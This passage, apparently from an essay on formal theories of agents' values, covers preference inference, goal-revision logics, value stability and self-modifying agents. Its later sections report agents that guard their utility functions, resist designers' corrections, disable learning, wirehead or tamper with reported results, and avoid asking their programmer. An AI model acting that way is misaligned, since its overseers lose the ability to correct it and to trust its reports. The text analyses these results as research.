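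Ngo's test counts a statement as a goal if the agent's credence in it responds to drives. This test violates invariance. Once Ruth is sitting at her mother's table, her credence that she has made it to lunch is 1, and no drive can raise it. Making it to lunch is therefore no longer a goal, though it is as welcome as ever. The violation is harmless because invariance concerns how welcome an outcome is, while a goal in this sense is something the agent is still pursuing.

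Lewis's argument would matter if someone tried to turn the remaining non-beliefs, such as FixDT's utility function or the drives in a belief web, into beliefs. A purely belief-based agent might replace them with beliefs about goodness, such as a credence that catching the train would be good. A theory of that agent would then need Broome's expected goodness or one of the other repairs, and would also have to explain where the beliefs about goodness come from.

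### Preferences and mistakes

Any attempt to infer an agent's preferences from what it does, or expects to do, also has to allow for the agent's mistakes. In "Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour, well or badly. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

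Suppose Ruth stays in bed every Sunday. She might be a perfect planner who wants to stay in bed. She might want lunch but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would get it. Or she might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help us tell these explanations apart, because "behaviour" here already means everything she would do in every situation.

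Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour, measured by the length of the shortest computer program, isn't enough to identify their preferences. Take a program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour. A few more lines turn it into a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever the program would do and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest reward is short too. The true account of her wishes and weaknesses also has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than this and may be a good deal longer. Negating the reward and having the planner minimise it produces the same behaviour and adds almost no length. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as an error, and behaviour alone can't provide them.

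If a belief-based agent predicts itself accurately, a full list of what it expects to do in each situation just describes its behaviour. Its predictions about itself therefore don't separate preferences from errors any better than watching it would. Its other credences can reveal mistaken beliefs, like those of the agent in the five-and-ten problem, but not failures to act well on correct beliefs. Professor Procrastinate may correctly believe that the review is worth writing and that he won't write it. His credences would be the same whether he preferred not to write it or was bad at doing what he preferred.

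Vazquez Nuñez suggests that behaviour reveals the only preferences there are, which amounts to assuming that the agent is a perfect planner. Ngo's limit rests on a subtler assumption, that whatever disappears as the drives weaken, such as Ruth's faith in the bus, is error and whatever remains is preference. This is sensible for wishful thinking but misclassifies bad habits, and nothing in the agent's beliefs shows that this is the right way to divide error from preference.

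### Rankings and ideals

A utility function ranks every outcome, but an agent may not need a complete ranking. Ngo's goal-models, such as the architect's model of her cathedral, specify an ideal and may leave many of the alternatives unranked.

A comment on *On Goal-Models* compares a goal-model to a program, and a preference ordering to the program's table of inputs and outputs. On this view, one can sometimes derive a preference ordering from a goal-model, but often only a partial or approximate one for a limited range of choices. One can't recover the goal-model from the ordering, because different programs can produce the same table.

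The commenter thinks the difference matters most when an agent discovers that something its values relied on doesn't exist. If Ruth learns that she was adopted, a utility function that scores lunches with her biological mother would now apply to a stranger. A goal-model that also represents her years of meals with the woman who raised her would give her a reason to keep visiting that woman. This advantage is plausible, but Ngo himself calls goal-models an inchoate idea, and nobody has yet specified one precisely enough to test it.

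*A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini 2021), presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, separates an agent's knowledge, values and preferences and gives exact rules for computing the preferences from the other two. Her knowledge determines which worlds she considers possible, and each of her values is the set of those worlds that satisfy it. In the resulting partial ranking, world v is at least as good as world w if and only if v satisfies every value that w satisfies. A world is ideal if it satisfies all of her values.

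Suppose Ruth values seeing her mother and keeping her promises, and she has promised to help a neighbour move house on Sunday.

| What Ruth does | Values satisfied | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Has lunch and helps the neighbour | Both | Ideal |
| Has lunch only | Seeing her mother | Above doing neither, not comparable with helping only |
| Helps the neighbour only | Keeping her promises | Above doing neither, not comparable with lunch only |
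| Does neither | None | Lowest |

If Ruth learns that the neighbour needs her at noon, the ideal world is no longer possible. Her values haven't changed, but she now has two best alternatives, and the logic permits either. Lorini mentions a variant, left for later work, that would rank worlds by how many values they satisfy. This would make every pair of worlds comparable, but only by giving all values the same weight, and it would rank her two alternatives equally.

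In Lorini's main example, two robots need to charge their batteries, but an obstacle blocks the charger and one or both of them must remove it. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other, and each knows that a robot exploits the other if it leaves the other to clear the obstacle alone. If each robot's values can all be satisfied together, it follows in the logic that each can rationally choose to help clear the obstacle and can't rationally choose to leave it. In any ideal world for the first robot, somebody has cleared the obstacle, and it can't have been the second robot alone, because then the first would have exploited the second.

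Agents in this logic don't automatically value the consequences of what they value. In another of Lorini's examples, Mary values inviting Ann to her party and values inviting Bob, but doesn't value inviting both, because they have just separated. Agents also don't have to value what they know is inevitable, so Ruth needn't value the sunrise. But if an agent knows that two statements are true in exactly the same possible worlds, she must value both or neither. Strategic Bomber can therefore avoid valuing the children's deaths only if he considers it possible for the deaths or the destruction of the factory to happen without the other. If he is sure that they go together, he must value the deaths too, as Terror Bomber does.

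Lorini also describes what happens when an agent adds a value. Suppose Ruth comes to value a restful Sunday, which she would have only by doing neither of the things she had planned. Having lunch used to be better than doing neither, but now the two are incomparable. Under the inclusion rule, a new value can remove comparisons but never create them, so an agent who keeps acquiring values becomes less and less able to rank her options.

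Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, use thresholds instead of ranking. An agent gives each value a weight and rejects any state of affairs that scores below that weight on that value. For example, someone who gives taste a low weight will drink good or bad coffee, while someone who gives it a high weight will reject bad coffee. The agent then acts to bring about acceptable states and remove unacceptable ones, without looking for the best state.

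In both systems the modeller supplies the values, and so can use the logic to distinguish a change in Ruth's preferences caused by news about her neighbour from one caused by a new value. This is much harder to do for an agent whose values are themselves patterns in its beliefs.

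## Whether values stay the same when the agent learns

When Ruth hears that her mother has flu, her credence that they will have lunch on Sunday falls. If a goal has to be likely, as Vazquez Nuñez proposes, the news has made her lose that goal. Other news might have left it in place, so a claim that values are stable has to specify what the agent learns.

Let K be an agent's present state, G(K) the set of its goals in that state, and K + e its state after it learns e. Let E be a class of possible evidence. A goal g that belongs to G(K) is stable through E if

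g ∈ G(K + e₁ + … + eₖ) for every finite series e₁, …, eₖ taken from E.

An agent's values are stable through E if every goal we count as one of its values is stable. We identify these goals by what is true of the agent now, so the claim that they are stable through E could be false. It would be trivially true if we defined values as goals that last.

Suppose a goal needs a credence above 0.8, and Ruth's credence in the lunch is 0.95. If she learns only that the railway has cancelled the 9:10, her credence drops to 0.88, since she can take a bus. If she learns only that no buses are running, it drops to 0.93. If she learns both, it drops to 0.4. The goal is stable through news about trains or buses alone, but not through a class of evidence that contains both. This is why the definition refers to a series of evidence.

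Probability theory alone gives Ruth a little stability. Her present credence is the average of the credences she might have after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely she considers each, so a high credence can't have a large chance of falling far. If her credence in g is c and the threshold is t, she should give a probability of at most (1 − c)/(1 − t) to its ever falling to t or below, by Ville's inequality. For the lunch, this limit is 0.05/0.2, or one in four.

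The bound is only Ruth's own estimate of the risk, and it doesn't help with long shots, where c starts below t. It also leaves out half of the definition, namely whether the lunch will still depend on what she does. Unless she is certain of the lunch, some possible news would end the goal, such as news that it won't happen.

### Goals on a ranked list

Logicians have studied belief revision in detail since the 1980s, but goal revision much less. Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge argued in "Towards a Theory of Intention Revision" (2007) that changes of intention can't be studied in isolation, because intentions depend on what the agent believes about the future and its own abilities. They built a simple model of an agent's mental states and defined operations for revising intentions within it.

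*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) gives more detailed rules for an agent with a ranked list of goals, which may conflict. Each goal is a condition on an entire possible future, such as "I get a PhD at some point" or "I am always rich". To decide what to pursue, the agent starts with every future compatible with what it knows and works down the list. At each goal, it keeps only the futures in which that goal comes true. If this would leave no futures, it skips the goal, which becomes inactive but stays on the list. The agent's chosen goals, which serve as its intentions, are whatever holds in all the remaining futures.

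In one example, an agent wants always to be rich, to get a PhD, and always to be happy, in that order of priority. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with always being rich and with always being happy, so she chooses wealth and happiness and skips the PhD. Then she goes bankrupt, so she can no longer always be rich. The PhD is next on the list and becomes active, and happiness becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD.

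In Khan and Lespérance's framework, an agent can stop pursuing happiness even though it hasn't achieved it, found it impossible or decided to drop it. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals don't allow this. Khan and Lespérance accept that their chosen goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions, because the agent reconsiders all its goals at each step to get the best available combination. The agent's ranked list of goals is much more stable. A goal leaves the list only when the agent performs a special action of dropping it, and a new goal enters only when the agent adopts it, which pushes lower goals down a level.

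They prove two theorems about persistence, both for goals that the agent can achieve once and for all, such as the PhD. One is that an unachieved goal stays on the list after any action other than dropping a goal. The other concerns chosen goals. Suppose the agent has chosen a goal that stands alone at its level and that it hasn't yet achieved. It will still have chosen that goal after the next event, provided that

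- the event isn't the dropping of any goal,
- the event isn't the adoption of a goal at the same level or a higher one, and
- the agent's knowledge and its higher-ranked chosen goals still leave the goal possible.

This is a theorem about value stability in the sense defined above, with E as the class of events that meet the conditions. The conditions exclude most of the ways in which an agent could lose a goal, but the theorem still guarantees that irrelevant news can't make an agent drop one. Some systems of this kind lack that guarantee. In one by Steven Shapiro and Gerhard Brewka, which Khan and Lespérance discuss, several goals can share a rank. If Ruth ranks learning Italian and learning the piano equally and has time for only one, she may switch from Italian to the piano after hearing something that affects neither. In an earlier system by Shapiro and others, by contrast, agents keep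 a requested goal until the requester cancels the request, even after they learn that the goal is impossible, and so end up with inconsistent goals.

Known side effects, such as the pain of a filling, count as chosen goals, as they do in Cohen and Levesque's logic. Learning can therefore add to an agent's chosen goals without changing what she is trying to achieve. For this reason, Khan and Lespérance define primary chosen goals, which come from a single active entry on the list. The patient's primary chosen goals include the filling but not the pain, even if she is certain it will hurt. A claim that an agent's values are stable should be about her primary chosen goals.

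The list can also show which goals are ends and which are means. In an earlier version of the work, *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance let the agent adopt a subgoal to serve a parent goal. If she decides to work hard in order to be rich, the new entry on her list is "always be rich and always work hard". When she drops the goal of being rich, she also drops every entry that implies it, including this one. If wealth becomes impossible, the joint entry becomes impossible too, and hard work stops being one of her chosen goals. The two versions of Ruth who behaved identically until a lie would have earned more trust also have different lists. One has "tell the truth" on her list, and the other has "be trusted and tell the truth".

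Honesty is harder to represent as a lasting value. Ruth can have "I am always honest" on her list of goals, but neither persistence theorem covers it, and a single lie makes it impossible to achieve. The goal then stays inactive permanently, because the framework represents knowledge, which is always true, rather than belief, so Ruth never discovers that she was wrong to think it impossible. One solution, which Khan and Lespérance don't discuss, is to give Ruth a separate goal for each day, that the day ends without her having lied. They allow infinitely long lists, and their example is an agent who wants to know the nth prime number for every n. If Ruth lies on Tuesday, Wednesday's goal is still on her list, and the persistence theorems apply to it.

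Ruth's honesty would then survive anything she learned, as long as honesty was possible and no higher goal ruled it out. But that is because learning can't change the list, just as it can't change her utilities in the standard model. The logic describes what happens when she drops a goal, but not what would make her drop it.

Célia da Costa Pereira and colleagues let learning affect desires directly. Their agent has rules that produce desires from its beliefs and other desires. One of Ruth's rules might be "if my mother is ill, want to take her soup". When she learns that her mother has recovered, no rule supports the desire and she loses it. Her rules change only if she adopts a new desire. This is closer to treating a value as a rule for producing goals, but the modeller has to supply the original rules.

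### What convergence settles

A logical inductor has no separate list of goals that could stay fixed while its beliefs change, but its credence in any single statement converges. This suggests that its goals also settle. The following argument for this is not a published theorem, though it uses only the convergence result and a threshold.

Let g be a fixed statement and t the threshold for being likely enough to be a goal. If the credence in g approaches a limit other than t, it eventually stays on the same side of t as the limit, so it can cross the threshold only a finite number of times. If the limit is exactly t, the credence can keep crossing forever. For example, if t is 0.7, the credence could be 0.7 + 1/2ⁿ on day n when n is even and 0.7 − 1/2ⁿ when n is odd, which would make it cross the threshold every day. A trader who kept buying one share at the low price and selling it the next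 day at the high price would make only $1 in total, so these swings don't let him exploit the market.

Under Vazquez Nuñez's definition, g must also depend on some action a, which means comparing the credence in g given a with the credence in g given not a. Each is a ratio of credences, so both converge as long as the credence in a doesn't approach 0 or 1, and it won't if the inductor never finds out whether a is true. But agents usually do find out what they did, so for an event with a date, convergence means little more than that the agent eventually learns what happened. By Sunday evening, Ruth knows that she took the train and had lunch with her mother, so the question of whether lunch is her goal no longer arises.

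A value such as honesty involves a new statement every day. Let hₙ be "I am honest on day n". Suppose Ruth tells the truth on weekdays and lies at weekends, and she expects this. Her credence in each hₙ converges to 1 if day n is a weekday and to 0 if it falls at a weekend. But each morning she is guided by her credence in that day's statement, which will always be high on weekdays and low at weekends. As with an inductor's daily actions, convergence doesn't limit how much credences differ from one statement to the next. Traders can't profit from the pattern either, because her forecasts are accurate. If her beliefs about her honesty are self-fulfilling, they are accurate because she holds them.

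One lie would permanently refute a single statement such as "I am honest every day." Even if Ruth never lies, her credence in that statement will settle below 1 unless her deductive process proves that she will always be honest, because an inductor never becomes certain of a statement that its deductive process neither proves nor refutes. If her credence settles below the threshold, honesty isn't one of her goals.

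Nothing she does today can make "I lie on only finitely many days" true or false, so a single lie doesn't refute it. Her honesty today might still be evidence about her character, and so about later days, but it might change her credence in the statement only slightly. Under a definition that requires a goal to depend on actions, the statement might therefore not count as a goal, even if she is nearly sure of it.

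Convergence also doesn't imply that the agent keeps its present goals. A credence that falls from 0.95 to 0.1 and stays there has converged. Two inductors that list their traders in different orders can receive the same evidence and settle on different self-fulfilling beliefs. For example, one agent may take the five forever while another takes the ten. Convergence can also take arbitrarily long, whereas value stability requires the goals an agent has today to withstand all the evidence in E.

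### Stable and unstable fixed points

To find out which goals survive, one has to look at what happens to a self-fulfilling belief after something disturbs it. A simple model uses the curve from the discussion of FixDT,

f(c) = 3c² − 2c³,

whose fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Suppose that, instead of picking the best of them as in FixDT, the agent only works out the chance that its present credence gives the event and adopts that chance as its next credence. It then repeats this, so that each new credence is f of the one before.

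Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the agent's distance from that point by roughly the slope of the curve there. The fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, because the distance shrinks, and unstable if the slope is greater than 1, because the distance grows. The slope of f is 6c(1 − c), which is 0 at both ends and 1.5 at c = 1/2. So 0 and 1 are stable and 1/2 is unstable, which is why the credences of two agents that start on either side of 1/2 move apart, one toward 0 and the other toward 1.

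| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| Starting from 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |

The same thing happens from every other starting point. The change in one round is

f(c) − c = c(1 − c)(2c − 1),

which is positive whenever c is between 1/2 and 1, and negative whenever it is between 0 and 1/2. A credence above one half therefore keeps rising towards 1, and a credence below one half keeps falling towards 0.

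Consider Ngo's example of a former alcoholic who has built his life story around being sober. Suppose c is his confidence that he will stay sober this week and f(c) is his chance of doing so. Ngo gives no equations, and nobody has measured such a curve for a real drinker. At first, his confidence and his chance of staying sober are both close to 1. Then something shakes him, perhaps a divorce or a bad night out. If his confidence falls to 0.6, it is back above 0.99 within six weeks. If it falls to 0.45, it keeps falling, to 0.43, 0.39 and 0.34, and is below 0.02 after seven weeks. In this model, his sobriety is stable through a single shock if and only if his confidence stays above one half.

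Several shocks can make him relapse even if one alone would not. If his confidence drops from 1 to 0.7, he is in no danger, and a week later it has risen to 0.78. If a second shock of the same size comes at that point, his confidence falls to 0.48 and he slides back into drinking. If the second shock comes another week later, his confidence falls only to 0.58 and he recovers.

A man in this position can observe whether he drank, but not f. Suppose that each week his confidence moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if he stayed sober and a fifth of the way towards 0 if he didn't. Starting from 0.99, he would have to drink in four successive weeks before his confidence fell below one half. If he treated one drink as proof that he had never really changed, it could fall that far in an evening. The psychologist Alan Marlatt described a similar reaction, the abstinence violation effect, which he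 thought helped turn a single lapse into a full relapse.

The position of the unstable point depends on the curve. With f(c) = c + c(1 − c)(c − 0.3), it is at 0.3 instead of 0.5, and a man whose confidence falls to 0.45 recovers. Perhaps celebrating milestones and telling friends lowers the unstable point, by giving him a fair chance of staying sober even in weeks when he doubts that he will. He would then protect his value both by keeping his confidence high and by changing how his behaviour responds to it.

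A drive towards sobriety can also help. If it raises his confidence by a further 0.02 each week, up to a maximum of 1, the unstable point on the original curve falls from 0.5 to about 0.46. If it adds more than about 0.096 a week, the unstable point and the stable point near 0 disappear, and he eventually recovers from any shock. But this protection requires him to be noticeably more confident than the evidence supports. In Ngo's limit of ideal rationality, where drives become vanishingly weak, the unstable point returns to 0.5, so an agent that is fully rational in that sense can lose a value through one sufficiently bad shock.

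The same mechanisms that keep a person sober in the model would keep a person drinking equally well. If someone is almost sure he will drink this week, his confidence that he will stay sober must rise above one half before it will keep rising without help. Professor Procrastinate would be in the same position after forty years of correct predictions that he wouldn't write his reviews.

### When the concepts change

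So far g has been the same statement before and after the agent learns. But learning can also change the concepts in which the agent states its goals. Suppose a sailor who counts whales as fish promises himself never to harm a fish, then learns that whales aren't fish. His promise as worded no longer rules out whaling, so he has to change the wording if he wants to go on sparing the same animals. The definition of value stability doesn't determine whether keeping the wording or sparing the same animals counts as keeping his goal, because it assumes that we can already identify g after his concepts change.

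A harder case arises when the old concept no longer corresponds to anything. *Values*, a short introduction to how agents might represent what they care about, explains that a utility function has to apply to the states of the agent's world model, which is a compressed and probably inaccurate version of the real world. As the agent learns, it may replace that model with one in which the old states don't appear. The utility function may then be meaningless, with no sensible way to update it. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. Someone whose main aim was the salvation of her soul would face one if she stopped believing in souls. *Values* adds that two agents with different world models have much the same problem when one is supposed to share the other's values.

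An agent can avoid the crisis if its values are defined directly over observations, since it keeps its senses when it changes its theories. *Values* calls this consistent but "fairly impoverished". If Ruth valued only the experience of seeing her mother across the table, a convincing hallucination would be as good to her as actually having lunch with her mother. Peter de Blanc proposed a different approach in "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" (2011). His agent looks for the mapping between the states of its new and old models that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. It then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to. This could work when the new model refines the old one, as when a person learns that water is made of molecules. It is less promising for the soul, which may have no counterpart in the new model.

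Khan and Lespérance's logic has a fixed vocabulary. They prove that adopting or dropping either of two logically equivalent goals has the same effect, so a change of wording makes no difference. The logic can also represent the sailor if he was always unsure whether whales were fish. When he learns that they aren't, he stops steering clear of them, but his goal remains the same set of futures. But if "fish" used to mean any large animal that swims in the sea, the logic can only represent the change as dropping one goal and adopting another, exactly as it would represent a change in what he values. The logic cannot represent the soul example at all, because its agents have only knowledge and so never had a false theory to give up.

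Logical inductors also use a fixed language, but it is rich enough to define new concepts, and an inductor can be uncertain about how these relate to old ones. It can assign credences to "I harm no fish", to "I harm no animal that a zoologist would call a fish", and to the claim that the two are equivalent. All three credences converge. If the sailor joins a whaling ship, "I harm no large sea creature" stops being likely, while the zoologist's version may remain a goal. An inductor can therefore represent the shift as a change in which statements are its goals. But it has no belief about which of them the sailor meant all along, and convergence doesn't provide one. Belief webs might do better, but Ngo would first have to settle what makes a statement in high-level concepts true.

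The model of the former drinker contains only a number for his confidence in the sentence "I will stay sober this week", so it would not show a change in what he means by "sober". He could at first mean drinking nothing, later allow himself beer, and eventually mean only not getting drunk. His confidence could stay near 1 throughout, and each prediction would be correct in the sense he meant it.

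He even has a motive for changing the meaning. If he drinks a beer at a wedding, he can either accept that he has lapsed, which may push his confidence below one half, or decide that beer doesn't count. Reinterpreting the word protects the belief, much as the university applicant kept his belief in his own success by losing interest in the better university. A person who counts the days since his last drink of any kind makes reinterpretation harder, because he would have to explain to his friends why the count didn't reset.

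## Whether values survive when the agent can change itself

The former drinker can weaken his resolution by reinterpreting a word, but an agent like Emmy, who can rewrite her own program, could delete hers. Steve Omohundro made an influential argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that she wouldn't want to. A "drive" in his paper is a tendency that almost any capable agent would have, and is unrelated to the forces in a belief web.

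### The case for protecting one's goals

Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. An agent decides whether to change itself as it decides anything else, by comparing expected consequences.
2. It judges those consequences by the goals it has now.
3. If its goals changed, it would act on the new ones.
4. Acting on the new goals would serve the present ones less well.
5. The change has no other benefit large enough to make up for this.
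6. The agent can foresee all of this.

It follows that the agent will refuse the change and try to stop anyone else from making it.

Suppose someone offers Ruth a pill that would make her love staying in bed on Sundays more than anything else. By her current utilities, setting off for lunch by train is worth 9.4 and staying in bed is worth 5. If she took the pill, she would stay in bed and be delighted, but that outcome is worth only 5 by her current utilities, so she refuses.

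The fifth premise can fail. If Ruth wanted only her mother's happiness, and a rich eccentric offered to pay for her mother to have daily company on condition that Ruth stopped caring about her, Ruth should accept. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but the agent has no other reason to keep it.

The second premise matters most. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how the conclusion depends on it. In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can therefore make any change to itself at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goals alone, one with less freedom should too. At each step the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1,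 and it maximises the expected value of

u₁ + γ·u₂ + γ²·u₃ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they calculate this sum. Applied to Ruth, and assuming that the pill would raise her utility for staying in bed to 10, the three calculations are as follows.

| Kind of agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | With the pill | Without it | Decision |
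|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Her present utilities | Her changed goals | 5 | 9.4 | Refuses |
| Hedonistic | The utilities she will have then | Her changed goals | 10 | 9.4 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | Her present utilities | Her present goals | 9.4 | 9.4 | Indifferent |

A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything, which raises its discounted sum of utilities to the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). In one of the paper's examples, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it make this change. It then has no interest in chess and needs only to prevent anyone from changing the function back. An ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing itself will affect what it does later, so it may damage itself by accident.

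Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Switching to a policy that would act badly after some possible observation has lower expected utility than keeping the first policy, so the switch would not be optimal. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster.

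The proof is short because the definition of a realistic agent already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem is still informative, because all three kinds of agent maximise perfectly but only the realistic one keeps its goals, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its goals. The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it, and that its observations don't depend on how it has changed itself. It doesn't rule out the agent cheating in other ways, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins.

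A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one, so it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to turn the learning off. It may also stop exploring, because exploring usually means taking actions it currently estimates to be worse, even though Garrabrant's agent learned to take the ten by exploring.

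### Agents that learn what to value

An agent that learns its values from people can also influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent has a credence of 0.5 that it should value cakes and 0.5 that it should value deaths, and it can ask its programmer first. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the cake.

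If the agent asks, it will do whatever it learns is right. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 when scored by the values the agent would then have, so it asks. Asking is worth only 1 when scored by the agent's present, undecided values, because each outcome counts for half as much, so it doesn't ask. Judging the future by present values protects a realistic agent's goals, but here it prevents the agent from finding out what its goals should be.

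Scoring by later values doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would answer "cake". Asking is now worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's credences stay at 0.5 until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids asking. If cakes had been easier to produce, the agent would have accepted a loss in order to ask, because the answer would have confirmed the values that were easier to satisfy.

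Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, its present credence that a value is correct must equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must value cakes already. The rule resembles Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which someone who knows her later credences should adopt them now. (The 2013 probabilistic logic uses a different reflection principle.) Armstrong's rule must also hold given any further fact. Otherwise an agent that doesn't yet know which option is easier could still gain by avoiding an answer such as "the right one is the harder one".

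Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that obeys this rule in general, so he also describes a simpler one, which receives compensation whenever its programmers change its utility function. If they replace u with v, its new utility is

v − E(v if the change happens) + E(u if something blocks it),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The agent expects to gain nothing by blocking or encouraging the change, and pursues u wholeheartedly until the change and v afterwards. But Armstrong concedes that before the change it will sacrifice any amount of what it is about to value for a tiny gain in what it values now.

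### Why proofs don't carry over to a successor

A realistic agent that can change itself has to predict how the new version will behave, which is difficult if that version is more capable. In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only after proving that the action is safe. A property of an agent "tiles" if each version passes it on to the next, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

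Suppose Emmy works like this, using a proof system T, and wants to build a successor that uses T and follows the same rule.

1. She may build the successor only if she can prove in T that whatever it does will be safe.
2. The successor will learn things that she doesn't know, so she can't check its future actions one by one. She has to reason from its rule.
3. The rule implies that if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.
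4. To conclude that b is safe, she needs to prove in T the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only if T also proves that b is safe.
6. She doesn't know which action b will be, so she needs the statement for every action. T would then prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones.

If T is reliable, it can't prove that its own proofs are correct in general, so Emmy can't approve the successor. This is strange, because she relies on every proof in T that she finds.

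Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add "φ is false" to T, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because T doesn't prove φ exactly when adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. Since T contradicts the assumption that φ is false, T proves φ.

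Emmy could use a stronger system than her successor's, one that includes the assumption that the successor's proofs are correct. But the successor would then need a still weaker system for its own successor. Each generation could prove less than the one before, even though agents usually build successors to improve on themselves.

A toy problem discussed on LessWrong shows two ways to get around the obstacle. A program should always accept chocolate when offered it, and should accept a successor only if that successor and all later ones will do the same. A program loses if it or a later successor refuses chocolate. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* has the program accept a successor when it can prove that the successor won't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. An exact copy easily meets this condition. Since the program can't lose on the first step, neither can any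 successor it accepts, so the program can't lose on the second step either, and the same holds for every later step.

The 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* changes what the program has to prove. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when a proof exists that the successor is good. When the program considers a copy of itself, it only has to check that the copy finds such a proof before accepting a successor, which the copy's rule requires.

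Both solutions still require trusting the proof system from outside to conclude that no successor ever refuses chocolate. The 2025 post calls its fix brittle and not new. Its program would reject a successor that accepts others after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists, even though such a successor seems just as safe. Proving that every future decision will come with a proof is also a weaker form of trust than Emmy wanted.

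### Credences instead of proofs

Emmy might do better with high credences than with proofs. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. An agent that uses the probabilistic logic from the same year must give credence 0 to the claim that it is both coherent and obeys the reflection principle, so it can't trust a copy of itself on the grounds that the copy meets both conditions.

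Logical inductors come closer. If Emmy were one, her present credence in "b is safe", conditional on her later credence in it being above 0.99, would be about 0.99 or more. This is a probabilistic version of the fourth step, which she couldn't prove in T. But like an inductor's other guarantees, it holds only in the long run, and a single early mistake could lead Emmy to change herself permanently. The result also concerns her own later credences, not those of a redesigned successor. And even if she trusted all of a successor's beliefs, she might not want to build it, because it could use them to pursue different goals.

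Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory. Such an agent makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. With other decision theories, an agent may want to rewrite itself even though its goals stay the same. Suppose a perfect predictor will toss a fair coin. On heads it will ask Emmy for $10, and on tails it will give her $100 if she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. Once she has seen heads, paying only loses her $10, and under most decision theories she should refuse. If she expects to refuse, she would do better on average to rewrite herself before the toss so that she will pay. An updateless agent would pay without being rewritten, so it has no reason to rewrite itself in this case.

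The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. For any plan in which the agent changes itself, another plan produces the same behaviour without the change. If only behaviour affects the outcome, the plan with the change can't be better. But since this agent makes no later decisions, it never has to trust its later self.

Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent chooses one response at a time, without knowing exactly what it will choose in other situations. Such agents can fall into traps like Dean's. Suppose an agent presses a button twice and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it should press red now. The theorem assumes that there are no such traps, that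 each self-modification changes only one response and has effects only through behaviour, and that the agent knows its own decision procedure. The agent must also estimate the value of its future best choice as highly as if it knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present the results as mathematical sketches.

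*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned and apparently unreviewed notes, tries to weaken the assumption about future choices. It argues that if the agent's estimates improve with experience in the right way, its average preference for modifying itself falls to zero over time. In one version, the agent has to try every combination of its ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely, so some of its experiments could be disastrous. The argument also assumes that the successor shares its predecessor's market of credences. It remains an open question whether the argument works for a successor with its own market, which is the case Emmy faces when she builds something new.

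### Systems built from neural networks

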